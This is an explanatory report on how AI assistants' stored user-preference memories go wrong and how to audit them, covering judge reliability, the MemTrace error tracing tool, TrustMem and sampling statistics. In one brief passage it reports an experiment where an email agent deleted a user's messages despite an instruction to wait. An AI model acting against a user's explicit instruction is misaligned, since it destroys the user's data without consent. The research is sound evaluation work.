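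Gemini also keeps a list of facts and preferences that the user asked it to save, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes". Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that a label usually appears under replies that used this list, but that Gemini sometimes displays the label incorrectly.

### Deleting a conversation

Claude's memory entries now remain after a user deletes the chat they came from. Claude previously kept a running profile, and Anthropic said that deleting a conversation removed it from that profile. A user who learned the old rule could now delete a chat and wrongly assume that its memory entries were deleted too.

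The move to topic files may also have caused losses. In August 2026 the help page told users who thought Claude had forgotten something in the migration to export their old memory and paste it back, highlighting the missing part. They had until 9 September to do this, so anyone who noticed a missing preference after that could not restore it this way.

Some organisations also set a retention period, after which Claude deletes memory entries that nobody has updated. Anthropic notes that parts of an entry can disappear while the rest stays. If the deleted part were "after 6 pm", a correct note would become wrong even though no summariser had misread Ruth. Anthropic gives no example of this happening, but an auditor of such an account would need to consider it. The organisation's logs wouldn't be enough to identify the cause, because they don't record members' edits to their memories.

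Deleting a note without its chat carries the opposite risk in ChatGPT, which may create new memories from chats still in the history if the user turns memory off and later turns it on again. A summariser that once misread the friend's peanut-free recipe could presumably misread it again. To remove information completely, the user must delete the saved memory, the original chat and every other copy, including any in files and connected apps. Deleting all of these also destroys the evidence of what the user said.

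Gemini ties its memory more closely to the chats. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that Gemini uses saved chats to generate "personalized insights", and that deleting a chat stops Gemini from using its information for personalisation. By default, Google deletes saved activity after 18 months, so a preference that Ruth mentioned once and still holds could be lost. To stop Gemini from using a preference that appears in both a chat and an email, Google says that the user must delete the chat and disconnect the email app, and that changes to the app's data may take days to affect Gemini.

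### Why complaints don't give an error rate

*I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, a first-person account in Tom's Guide, criticizes a Gemini feature that tailors replies using past chats and other Google apps. The writer complains that Gemini brought up remembered details nearly every time, often instead of addressing the question, and prefers how ChatGPT recalls an old conversation when asked.

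This is one person's experience, and the complaint is about relevance, so the remembered details may all have been correct. But a stale preference could produce much the same complaint. If Gemini kept recommending aisle seats to someone who had come to prefer the window, the irritated user might think it was overusing its memory before suspecting that the note was outdated. To tell which was true, someone would have to read the note, find out when the system wrote it, and ask the user what they want now.

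Often, a note can no longer be checked against its source chat. The chat may be gone, or the product may not show which one it was. Without the source, an entry like "avoids peanuts" could be an invention or something the user said two years ago and forgot.

People are also more likely to complain about errors they can see. A user would notice a deleted inbox within minutes but could easily miss that a dinner suggestion was needlessly dairy-free. Counting complaints would therefore exaggerate obvious failures and miss most of the subtle ones. The real coding sessions examined earlier avoid this problem, because researchers had the full conversations and did not pick them for having gone wrong. However, the researchers were testing compaction in a coding agent, not stored preferences in a personal assistant.

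The companies have far more of the necessary data than anyone else. OpenAI has published some scores, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that ChatGPT scored 55.3 percent for following preferences in 2025. Like the scores already mentioned, this one is based on the assistant's replies rather than its stored notes.

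## How reliable automatic judges and error tracing are

Researchers usually test memory by grading replies, as OpenAI did. They can also compare stored entries with the source conversation, or check whether the assistant's later behaviour follows the user's preference. On a large scale, all three methods usually depend on an LLM judge, whose mistakes affect the results.

### Three ways to look for an error

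Here is how each method would work on Ruth's notes.

| Method | An error it would catch | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question that the memory should answer | "Can I have yoghurt for breakfast?" gets a no, because the note says only "avoids dairy" | The same faulty note, if the question is about dinner |
| Compare each entry with its source conversation | "Likes boutique hotels", which Ruth never said | "Hates window seats", if that was true last year and she has since changed her mind |
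| Observe later behaviour | The assistant books a hotel without asking | The booking rule is missing, but the assistant happens to ask anyway |

A correct answer is weak evidence that the entry behind it is right. Garg and colleagues describe a case in which the stored conversation contained the false claim that blood in the veins is blue. Asked what colour blood turns in air, the system retrieved an irrelevant note about fortune cookies. The model still answered correctly that it turns bright red, presumably from general knowledge.

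In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) had a model answer each question with and without the retrieved memories, which lets a tester discount anything the model would have got right without them. The retrieved memories made no difference to the answer for 6.6 to 29.2 percent of questions, depending on how the system stored and searched its memories.

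A wrong answer doesn't prove that the stored entry is wrong, either. Another of Garg and colleagues' characters, Amara, writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The store had enough information to recover that condition, but the system retrieved a vaguer note about "certain visits to places". The model then answered "maybe" instead of "no" when asked whether Amara would write from a distant resort. Someone who saw only that answer might have tried to fix the summariser when the problem was retrieval.

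Comparing entries with the conversation avoids both problems. In an example from *HaluMem*, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their old dislike, but the system stores "dislikes parrots". A judge with both texts can find this reversal before it affects any reply. Checking each entry against the conversation can reveal inventions and distortions, but not omissions, because an omitted preference has no entry to check. To find omissions, the judge must also look in the store for each preference expressed in the conversation.

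The assistant's behaviour is closest to what users care about, but it reveals a lost preference only when that preference matters and the assistant acts against it. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent deleted nothing in most of the sessions where the instruction to wait was lost. It also deleted emails in two sessions where the instruction was kept, so a violation doesn't prove a memory error.

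### How often judges agree with people

MemOS wrote 71,793 entries in HaluMem's Medium test alone, too many for people to check. Researchers therefore use an LLM judge and, at best, compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones. Asking a model to audit its own claims is no substitute, because models have proved unreliable at this.

| Study | What the judge decided | Human check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
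| Garg and colleagues | Whether a memory failed, and at which step | 364 verdicts from 100 examples | 98.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a summary still contained a constraint | 50 summaries | 100% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Whether an answer was correct | 200 answers | 92% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Why a wrong answer was wrong | 200 wrong answers | 88% |
| *HaluMem* | Whether entries, updates and answers were correct | None reported for the judge | – |

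Garg and colleagues' judge agreed with the human graders on 98.4 percent of verdicts and disagreed on only six. In all six, both found a failure but classified it differently. Four confused storage errors with summary errors, and two confused summary errors with retrieval errors. Garg and colleagues attribute the high agreement to the short texts, which make classification simple. They don't report how many people graded the sample or whether the graders could see the judge's verdicts. The sample contained no reasoning errors, so it didn't test whether the judge recognises them.

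High agreement shows that the judge and the graders apply the categories the same way, but the categories may be inconsistent. For example, Garg and colleagues call the case of Pixel and the kitchen windowsill a storage failure because the notes lost the word "only". In another case, a terrier named Nacho performs his barking routine only from the upstairs balcony, but the notes say that he "usually" begins it there. They call this a reasoning failure because, in their view, the memory was correct and the model misused it. But these notes lost "only" too, so anyone counting lost qualifiers should probably count both cases.

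Wang and colleagues had one person check 50 summaries, half of which the judge, GPT-5.4, had marked as keeping the constraint. The annotator, who couldn't see the judge's verdicts, reached the same verdict on all 50. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 98.5 percent of 1,985 cases, although two models can make the same mistakes.

With only 25 examples of each verdict, a perfect score is consistent with an error rate of up to about 11 percent. Most of the verdicts were "missing", so even a low error rate on those could change the results noticeably. The open-weight summarisers kept 9 percent of constraints on average, but if 5 percent of the "missing" verdicts were wrong, the true figure would be nearly 14 percent. The loss would still be severe, so the main finding doesn't depend on a perfect judge, but small differences between summarisers are less certain.

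Human annotators in *HaluMem* reviewed the dataset's answer key and questions, not its judge, GPT-4o. The paper reports no comparison between people's verdicts and the judge's, although the judge had the harder task of deciding when an entry deserved half marks. If people had graded a hundred of the entries outside the answer key, we would have a much better idea of why those entries seemed to score so badly.

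*HaluMem* used GPT-4o both to write answers and to grade them, and *MemFail* used GPT-5-mini for both tasks. A model may give higher grades to answers that resemble its own. To reduce this risk, Deng and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade answers written by GPT-4.1 mini.

An automatic judge can agree with human annotators on most cases and still perform poorly on one type of error. In Yuan and colleagues' sample, human annotators found 39 cases in which the model had received a relevant memory and failed to use it properly. The judge recognised only 23 of them and called the other 16 retrieval failures. The paper's text gives the overall agreement as 85 percent, but the counts in its table come to 176 out of 200, or 88 percent.

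All of these checks used fairly narrow questions. In tests by Ramnath and colleagues, GPT-5 did little better than guessing at the harder task of finding changed meanings in ordinary conversation summaries. A judge that reliably detects when a summary omits "book nothing until I confirm" may still accept "avoids dairy" when that changes what the user meant.

### When the answer key is wrong

Deng and colleagues reviewed 230 cases in which the judge had marked a memory system's answer as wrong. The system was at fault in 160 of them. In 67, the test's answer key was wrong or the conversation didn't support it. The judge had rejected an acceptable answer in only three. Checking the answer key may therefore be a better use of time than replacing the judge.

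The review covered only answers marked wrong, so it doesn't show how often the judge accepted bad ones. In Yuan and colleagues' sample, people rejected 9 of the 138 answers that the judge had accepted. Accepting bad answers makes a memory system look better than it is, and a later review of its failures won't include them.

### What counts as a retrieval failure

Yuan and colleagues tested whether how a system writes its memories matters more than how it searches them. They stored the LoCoMo conversations as raw chunks of three turns, as extracted facts in the style of Mem0, and as one-paragraph summaries of each session. They then searched each store by meaning, by keyword, and by a combination of the two in which GPT-5.2 picked the best results. GPT-5-mini answered 1,540 questions, using five retrieved entries for each.

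The search method affected accuracy more than the form of storage did. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1 percent with keyword search to 77.2 percent with the combined search. The paper reports that the form of storage changed accuracy by only 3 to 8 points, but its results show a 13-point gap between forms with keyword search. Raw chunks gave the highest accuracy with the other two search methods.

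The researchers also classified the wrong answers. Retrieval failures affected 11.4 to 46.3 percent of all questions, and failures to use a relevant memory affected 3.9 to 8.1 percent. However, they also count it as a retrieval failure when the store never contained the necessary detail. If Ruth asked about yoghurt for breakfast and the system fetched "avoids dairy", the search would have worked, but the judge could still record a retrieval failure because the note lacks "after 6 pm".

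With the combined search, retrieval failures rose from 11.4 percent for raw chunks to 15.1 percent for extracted facts and 18.2 percent for summaries. Some of this rise probably comes from details that the writing step discarded, but the stored entries also differ in length and wording, which affects how easily a search finds them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separately measure how much was lost during writing, so their results don't show that summariser errors are rare.

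### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Deng and colleagues' tool, MemTrace, is designed to make that separation by tracing a wrong answer back to the operation that caused it.

1. **Record what the system does.** Developers add tracing statements to the memory system's code. As the system runs, they build a graph of variables and operations. A variable is a piece of data, such as a message, a memory entry or an answer. An operation, such as extracting, updating or retrieving, turns some variables into others, and the links show what went in and what came out.
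2. **Choose where to start.** MemTrace combines the question with its correct answer and searches the original messages for the evidence. It puts up to eight likely messages on a list, along with the question.
3. **Inspect the earliest item.** A language model takes the oldest variable on the list and examines every operation that used or produced it.
4. **Follow the information.** If an operation worked correctly, the model adds its relevant outputs to the list, which holds up to 16 variables. It then repeats the inspection until it finds the fault or reaches 200 steps.

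The target is the "earliest decisive faulty operation". An operation is decisive if it meets three conditions:

- Its output is wrong.
- Every operation that fed into it worked correctly.
- Correcting its output would lead to the right answer, assuming that every later operation then worked perfectly.

MemTrace should return the earliest decisive operation. Deng and colleagues write this target as o\* = argmin t(o), taken over all decisive operations, where t(o) is the time when operation o ran.

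Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that she can't have yoghurt for breakfast. Starting from her original message, the model reaches the extraction operation, which turned "no dairy after 6 pm, though earlier is fine" into "avoids dairy". No earlier operation was faulty, and if the full rule had been stored, a system that otherwise worked perfectly would have told her she could have the yoghurt. The extraction is therefore the decisive fault. If the extracted entry had included the hour and a later update had removed it, that update would be the decisive fault.

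For the third condition, the model has to judge what would have happened if the entry had been corrected. MemTrace doesn't correct the entry and rerun the system, because that could mean replaying hundreds of later messages, and a later operation might fail anyway.

Assuming that later operations work perfectly also affects the counts. If the summariser drops "after 6 pm" and the search then misses the note, the case counts as a summariser failure under this definition but as a retrieval failure under Yuan and colleagues' definition. Two studies of the same failures could therefore report different main causes without either being wrong.

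The definition also assumes a single decisive fault. If Ruth asks for a dinner that suits both her and a friend who can't eat peanuts, and the store has lost both restrictions, correcting only one would still produce an unsuitable menu. Deng and colleagues describe how to extend the definition to the smallest set of faults that would need correcting, but MemTrace doesn't yet search for such sets.

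### How often the tracing is right

The team tested MemTrace on the 160 genuine failures, 40 from each of four systems. Long-context memory kept recent conversation in the model's input, and RAG stored and searched raw text. The other two systems were Mem0 and EverMemOS, which has a more elaborate search stage.

The best results came from GPT-5.4. The table compares MemTrace with a baseline in which the model received the last 600,000 tokens of the log. MemTrace-OBS is a variant that searches the operations by keyword instead of following the links.

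| Method | Correct type of error | Correct operation | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the end of the log | 51.9% | 18.8% | 1.17 million |
| MemTrace | 54.4% | 38.1% | 1.88 million |
| MemTrace-OBS | 53.8% | 46.3% | 0.30 million |

Even the best method named the wrong type of error almost half the time and the wrong operation more than half the time. The differences in the first column are too small to mean much, because 2.5 percentage points is four cases out of 160. A model can often get the type right just by knowing where a system usually fails. Tracing helps much more with finding the exact operation than with naming the type.

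Results varied a lot between systems. On Mem0, the closest of the four to a store of user preferences, MemTrace found the right type in 70.0 percent of cases and the right operation in 59.2 percent. Following the links from the original message suits Mem0 because its faults often occur early, when it extracts or updates facts. On EverMemOS, where more faults occur during retrieval and answering, MemTrace found the right operation in only 7.5 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for the variant.

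Error tracing improves with better models and better information. Overall, MemTrace-OBS identified the right operation in 9.4 percent of cases with GPT-4.1 mini and 46.3 percent with GPT-5.4, so a newer model may well improve on these figures. Giving MemTrace the messages that contained the evidence and a description of how the system works raised its score from 44.2 to 58.3 percent on the three systems other than long-context memory.

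The labels are uncertain. Five of the paper's authors annotated the cases. Three people labelled each case independently, then settled on a final label by majority vote or discussion. In the first round, pairs of annotators disagreed on 3 to 46 percent of cases, and Mem0 and EverMemOS were especially difficult. The annotation software could also show them the output of a preliminary tracing algorithm, which may have influenced their labels. Labels from outside annotators who didn't see that output would give a better estimate of how much of the remaining error comes from MemTrace.

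The test also contained no deletion errors. Only Mem0 supports deletion, and deletions made up about 1 percent of its changes to the store. It is therefore unknown how well MemTrace would trace a wrongly deleted preference.

### Using the diagnoses to improve a memory system

Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful if many of them point to the same fault. Deng and colleagues used MemTrace to revise three of Mem0's prompts, those for extracting facts, updating the store and answering questions. They ran Mem0 on three LoCoMo conversations. After each one, MemTrace traced the failures, and GPT-5.4 rewrote only the prompts involved in the faulty operations.

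On seven other conversations, the share of correct answers rose from 59.08 to 66.70 percent. Without the tracing, the same procedure reduced it to 44.73 percent. That comparison is rather unfair to the untraced version, which had to rewrite all three prompts after seeing only the final answering step. The scores count correct answers, so they don't show how many more facts the revised Mem0 stored correctly.

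In this experiment, MemTrace was given the correct answers and the messages that supported them, among other help. Nobody prepares these in ordinary use. Deng and colleagues tested the first search without the correct answer. Using the question and the system's wrong answer, the search found 62.2 percent of the relevant messages, compared with 70.3 percent when it had the correct answer. But the model still needs the correct answer to identify which operation prevented the system from giving it.

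Sometimes the user supplies the correct answer. If Ruth replies "I can have yoghurt in the morning", a developer has both the wrong answer and its correction. Tracing the error would also require a record of every operation since her original message, which only the company running the assistant could have made.

Error tracing starts from a wrong answer that somebody noticed, so it misses faulty notes that haven't yet caused one. This is a serious limit, because most of the faulty notes in *Ground Truth First* caused no such answer. To find those notes, an auditor has to read the stored notes and compare them with what the user said.

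## Designing an audit of stored preferences

A memory system can check a note against the conversation while writing it, before any later reply relies on it. An audit examines the stored notes afterward to find errors that the first check missed. Researchers have built and tested several ways to check notes as they are written, but have done much less work on audits.

### Checking each update as the system writes it

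*TRUSTMEM*, by Tianyu Yang and colleagues at Samsung Electronics and the University of Notre Dame, trains a small model to keep better notes by having another model inspect every change. The memory model reads its input in chunks. After each chunk it can write an entry, revise one, prune one that no longer holds, or do nothing. The other model, called the verifier, sees the chunk, the changes and the entries they touched, and checks three things:

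- **Coverage:** whether the update kept the important information in the chunk.
- **Preservation:** whether valid older entries survived without unjustified deletion or distortion.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the chunk or the earlier memory supports everything new.

If the update recorded nothing from Ruth's booking instruction, it would fail on coverage. If it recorded her seat preference but deleted her dairy rule, it would fail on preservation. If it added "likes boutique hotels", it should fail on faithfulness.

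The verifier gives each update a score from 0 to 1. During training, the memory model produces eight candidate updates for the same chunk. If the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.15, training on that pair makes the model more likely to write the better one. Yang and colleagues use rankings because the scores may be poorly calibrated, and a verifier that scores everything 0.2 too high still ranks the candidates correctly. In their tests, using the scores only as a reward gave an average task score of 60.3, and adding the rankings raised it to 66.3.

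The paper describes no rule for blocking an update because of a low score once the model is in use. The similar system in *Verifiable Memory* (2026) turns off its verifiers after training and keeps only simpler checks, such as whether the entry to be changed exists.

### What TrustMem's error rates mean

Yang and colleagues report how often an update contained a major error, and how far each rate was below the best competing system's. The last column is calculated from the other two.

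| Error | TrustMem | Relative reduction | Implied rate for the best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 8.08% | 40.1% | about 13.5% |
| Corruption (a fact changed or mixed up) | 0.14% | 79.1% | about 0.67% |
| Hallucination | 0.01% | 50.0% | about 0.02% |

The 50 percent reduction in hallucinations is a difference of one update in 10,000. The test material comes from *Mem-α* (2025), whose tables imply about 4,200 chunks, so a single hallucination would give a rate of 0.02 percent. The reduction in omissions is much more substantial, at about five updates in every 100.

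Only 9 of the 463 test items are personal dialogue like Ruth's conversation. Most of the rest are encyclopedia passages, book chapters and sentences to classify.

It is also unclear how independent the evaluation is. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the paper describes the verifier only as a frozen language model, so the two could be the same. Even if they differ, the judge checks for omission, corruption and hallucination, which are the same as failures of coverage, preservation and faithfulness. TrustMem was trained on those criteria and its competitors were not. The judge counted only errors likely to harm later answers, so it may not have counted a missing "after 6 pm", and the paper reports no human check of its verdicts.

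HaluMem is a better test because TrustMem was never trained on it. On HaluMem, TrustMem stored 56.7 percent of the items in full and had an F1 score of 69.5. The paper presents that score as 12.1 points above the strongest earlier system, Mem0, but leaves out MemOS, which scored 79.7 in HaluMem's own results. The paper also doesn't report how many of the assistant's false claims TrustMem stored. The training probably helps, but a system with an omission rate of 8 percent per update can still lose a large share of what a user said.

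### Why these checks let bad notes through

Several researchers have tested using models to accept or reject notes. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) gave three open-weight models 391 real notes written by memory systems, 78 of which lacked support in the conversation. The models accepted between 59 and 90 percent of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and method.

One of the notes described a simulated user as actively building a sports academy with her friends' support. In the conversation, she hoped to establish an academy and, separately, had supportive friends. Nothing in the conversation showed that she had started building it or that her friends were supporting the project.

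Asking for more thorough checks can make a model reject valid notes. When Liu and Zhao asked the gatekeepers to confirm four additional details, all true, Gemma's acceptance of valid notes fell from 93.3 to 2.6 percent and Llama's fell from 97.4 to 35.5 percent, while Qwen's barely changed.

Checkers can also miss more when the evidence is spread over many conversation turns, which is how people usually reveal their preferences. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a checker whose recall fell from 1.00 to 0.58 in such cases.

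A note can also go wrong after passing the check, so a store that has passed still needs checking again later. Liu and Zhao followed notes through repeated rewriting and looked for changes in whether they described an event as planned, uncertain or real. With Gemma, the share of notes with such a change rose from 15.8 percent at first writing to 78.1 percent by the fourth round. The notes differed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

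### An audit of the existing store

There appears to be no established standard for auditing stored preferences. The procedure below combines methods from separate studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Sample conversations at random, including those that produced no memory entry. List the lasting preferences in each one before opening the store, then look for them there.
2. Sample memory entries separately, and find the user's words behind each.
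3. Compare the two versions on qualifier, polarity (for or against), speaker, certainty and date.
4. Rate the harm each error could do.
5. Plant known preferences in test accounts and see what the system stores.
6. Compare the assistant's replies with a suspect entry present, corrected and removed.
7. Ask the user about cases that the records can't settle.

The first two steps compare stored preferences with conversations in both directions, as medical researchers already do with AI-written notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which two doctors compared every sentence of 450 AI-written notes with the consultation, and every sentence of the consultation with the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors found 191 unsupported sentences in the notes and 1,712 relevant sentences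 missing from them, which they would not have found by checking only the sentences in the notes.

### Linking an entry to the user's words

An entry with a missing source link isn't necessarily invented. In Liu and Zhao's data, the passages that the system cited were insufficient for 42.5 percent of notes from one source and 51.0 percent from the other, but a search of the earlier conversation found adequate support for about 60 percent of those notes. The auditor should therefore search the conversation before recording an entry as invented, and mark it unresolved if the search was incomplete.

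A correct link also doesn't prove that the entry is current, as *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out, so the auditor has to look for later statements on the same subject. Even if the entry is current, the link shows only that the user made the statement. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a system that validates facts against their sources, notes that the user may have been sarcastic or mistaken.

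*MEME* (2026), a memory test, links each fact to the first user message that conveys it and does not use the assistant's messages. To interpret replies such as "yes, always that kind", the auditor would also need the assistant's previous message, as the constraint extractor did.

Asking annotators simple questions produces more stable labels than having them choose from a list of error types. Liu and Zhao asked their model annotators whether a claim was definite enough to check, whether the evidence supported it and whether the evidence contradicted it, then derived the label by rule. Across reworded guidelines, the answers were more stable (0.81 to 0.91) than labels chosen directly (0.69 to 0.78). They also counted a later change of mind as an update, not a contradiction, so Ruth's second statement about window seats would update her first.

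The comparison below is for a particularly bad version of Ruth's notes, all written after the trip-planning conversation. The harm ratings are illustrative, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| In the conversation | In the store | What differs | Finding | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dairy after 6 pm | Avoids dairy | Qualifier | Distortion | 2 |
| Used to hate window seats, now prefers them | Hates window seats | Polarity | Reversal | 2 |
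| Might go vegetarian next year | Vegetarian | Certainty and date | Distortion | 3 |
| Book nothing until I confirm | No entry | Everything | Omission | 4 |
| Peanut-free recipe for a friend | Avoids peanuts | Person concerned | Invention | 2 |
| Assistant suggests boutique hotels, no response | Likes boutique hotels | Speaker | Invention | 2 |

The form should record whom a statement concerns as well as who made it. In the case of the peanut entry, Ruth did ask for the recipe, so recording only the speaker would not reveal the mistake.

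### Weighting errors by harm

A simple count of errors gives the booking instruction and the hotel preference equal weight. Medical audits can distinguish errors by the harm they could cause, but few do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the potential harm to patients.

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven commercial products that write up consultations. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the researchers averaged the ratings to get the error's weight, *w*. The linear score adds up the values of *w*, and the exponential score adds up the values of e^*w* − e, which is 4.67 for a weight of 2, 17.4 for 3 and 51.9 for 4.

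On the linear scale, Ruth's six errors total 15, and the missing booking instruction accounts for 27 percent of that. On the exponential scale, the errors total about 88, and the missing instruction accounts for 59 percent. Neither scale is objectively correct, so an auditor should choose one before seeing the results and publish the unweighted counts too.

The ratings should also reflect what the assistant can do. Losing the booking instruction is nearly harmless if the assistant can't book anything. Omitting a real peanut allergy could be fatal, while wrongly recording "avoids peanuts" is a nuisance.

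### Planting test preferences

An auditor who plants preferences in test conversations knows the right answers and needs no private data. The conversations should include qualified preferences like Ruth's, stated early and in passing, and decoys such as a friend's allergy or a suggestion the user ignores.

The auditor must confirm that each preference appears in the finished dialogue. *MEME* uses a second model to check this, including whether a conditional rule kept its conditional form. Such details are easy to overlook. For example, Scidonia's *How Do You Measure an LLM's Memory?*, a company's account of its own evaluation, lists "The API must ship by 15 May" and "Deadline for the API: end of Q2" as two ways to express the same fact, although the second quarter normally ends on 30 June, not 15 May.

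### Testing whether an entry changes behaviour

The next step is to find out what a faulty entry does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends at least three conditions for testing what memory contributes, with everything else held fixed. For "avoids dairy", the auditor could use these:

| Memory given to the assistant | Request for breakfast ideas | Request for a late snack |
|---|---|---|
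| "Avoids dairy" | No yoghurt, wrongly | No dairy, correctly |
| "No dairy after 6 pm" | Yoghurt is possible | No dairy, correctly |
| No entry | Yoghurt is possible | Dairy is possible, wrongly |

Each request needs several runs because the assistant might leave out yoghurt by chance. Both requests are necessary because the breakfast request shows the harm of the distorted entry, and the late-snack request shows the harm of deleting that entry instead of correcting it.

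The auditor should write down the expected replies in advance. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) found that a change in behaviour was not enough to identify a false memory unless it was compared with the expected behaviour. Removing even a correct dairy rule should change what the assistant suggests at night.

Liu and Zhao ran a similar experiment. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points on questions that depended on the distorted detail. Removing the memory raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that only that memory could answer. The effects are so large because the researchers chose questions whose answers depended on the memory.

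### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A large audit will need an LLM judge, and the share of entries it flags is not the error rate. Suppose it catches 90 percent of faulty entries, wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones and flags 12 percent overall. If *e* is the true error rate, the share flagged is 0.90*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*). Setting this equal to 0.12 gives:

*e* = (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 8.2%

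In a store of 1,000 entries, about 82 would be faulty. The judge would flag 74 of them along with 46 correct entries, so more than a third of its flags would be false alarms.

The correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. Suppose the 90 and 5 percent came from 100 faulty and 100 sound entries labelled by people, and the judge then checked 1,000 others. The paper's formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 1.5 to 13 percent for the share of faulty entries.

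Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, because most entries are sound. With 1,000 labelled sound entries instead of 100, the interval would narrow to roughly 5.5 to 11 percent. But if people checked 200 random entries themselves, their estimate would be accurate to within about 4 points, which is better than the judge's estimate with 200 labels. At error rates this low, a judge like this one is more useful for finding entries to fix than for estimating the error rate.

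The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak. Its denominator is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when this difference is small. In the study by Ramnath and colleagues, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 55 percent on changed meanings, which implies a denominator of only 0.10. An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate could then move the estimate by almost ten points.

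A judge that misses most faults can also make a store look more accurate than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in a transaction agent. At that rate, if the judge flagged one case in ten, 29 to 56 percent of cases could be faulty. If it flagged none, the result would reveal almost nothing about how many were faulty.

The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate throughout the sample, so the auditor should measure its accuracy separately for each kind of error. If the judge flags fewer entries than its false-alarm rate predicts, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the same correction on scientific reviews, set such results to zero.

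### How many entries to check

An audit that finds no errors can miss a low error rate. If 1 percent of entries were faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain no faulty ones about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit. Supporting a rate as low as TrustMem's 0.01 percent for hallucinations would take about 30,000 updates with no hallucinations.

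This calculation assumes that the reviewers miss nothing and that the entries are independent. Three hundred entries from ten users are not independent, because one user's odd phrasing could cause the same mistake many times. It is better to take a few entries from each of many users. To calculate the uncertainty, the auditor can resample whole users, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did with whole papers.

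A random sample may contain very few standing instructions, though errors in these can do the most harm. An auditor could check every standing instruction and one in ten of the other entries, then count each error among the others ten times when estimating the total number of errors.

Omissions take more work to measure because the sample size is the number of preferences the auditor has looked for in the summaries, and many conversations contain none. If one conversation in five contained a single lasting preference, the auditor would have to read about 1,500 conversations to find 300.

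### When to ask the user

Only Ruth can settle some doubts, but asking her to review everything would leave her to do the audit herself. *What should AI forget?* (2026) makes the same criticism of existing memory controls, which depend on users to notice what the system should not have kept and to repair it one memory at a time.

Whether an assistant needs to ask the user to confirm a stored preference depends on what it is about to do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a delivery address stored sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably use it for routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. In simulated tasks, their system chose its checks according to the action and spent 33.9 percent less on checking than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action.

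In simplified form, the rule is that the assistant should ask the user about an entry if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, exceeds the cost of asking. If an entry has an 8 percent chance of being wrong and Ruth would pay £1 to avoid the interruption, the assistant should ask when a mistake would cost her more than £12.50. It can suggest a boutique hotel without asking, but it should check before paying a non-refundable deposit on one.

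The question should include the qualifier missing from the note, as in "Do you avoid dairy all day, or only in the evening?" If the question is just "Do you avoid dairy?", a user who avoids it only in the evening may say yes and confirm the faulty note.

### Privacy and cost

The audit requires a person or a model to read private conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and confirmed that ChatGPT made almost all of them without being asked, so many people may not know what an auditor would find. Ruth can consent to a review of her own chats, but the friend whose peanut restriction she mentioned in them has not consented.

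Test accounts avoid the problem for planted preferences. For real preferences, a company could run the judge on its own systems and publish only the counts, while outside reviewers check a smaller sample from users who agree. Outside researchers can also ask users to request their data and donate it, as Dash and colleagues did under the GDPR. The researchers then have the messages and entries, but they can't rerun a reply with one entry changed. Even developers often lack a record of which memories influenced an answer, according to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025).

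Linking each stored preference to a quotation from the chat makes the audit easier but, like verbatim storage, creates another copy of what the user said. If the user deletes the chat, the quotation should be deleted too. The auditor should then record the preference as uncheckable, since counting it as invented would penalise the company for honouring the user's request.

A judge that uses more tokens doesn't necessarily detect more errors. When Liu and Zhao had Qwen check each part of a note separately, it detected 29 percent of unsupported relations, compared with 61 percent for a single overall judgement, and used 2.2 times as many tokens. Having people review high-harm entries and measure the judge's accuracy is probably more useful than running a second automatic pass over everything.

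### Whether missed or false memories do more harm

The essay *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision* argues that false memories harm users more than forgotten ones. If the assistant forgets something, the user repeats it once, but a false entry can affect replies for weeks. The essay's author turned off ChatGPT's memory because it kept applying an outdated dietary preference. The essay also describes a Mem0 user who accumulated 10,134 entries in 32 days and kept 224 after a manual clean-up, only 38 of which needed no changes.

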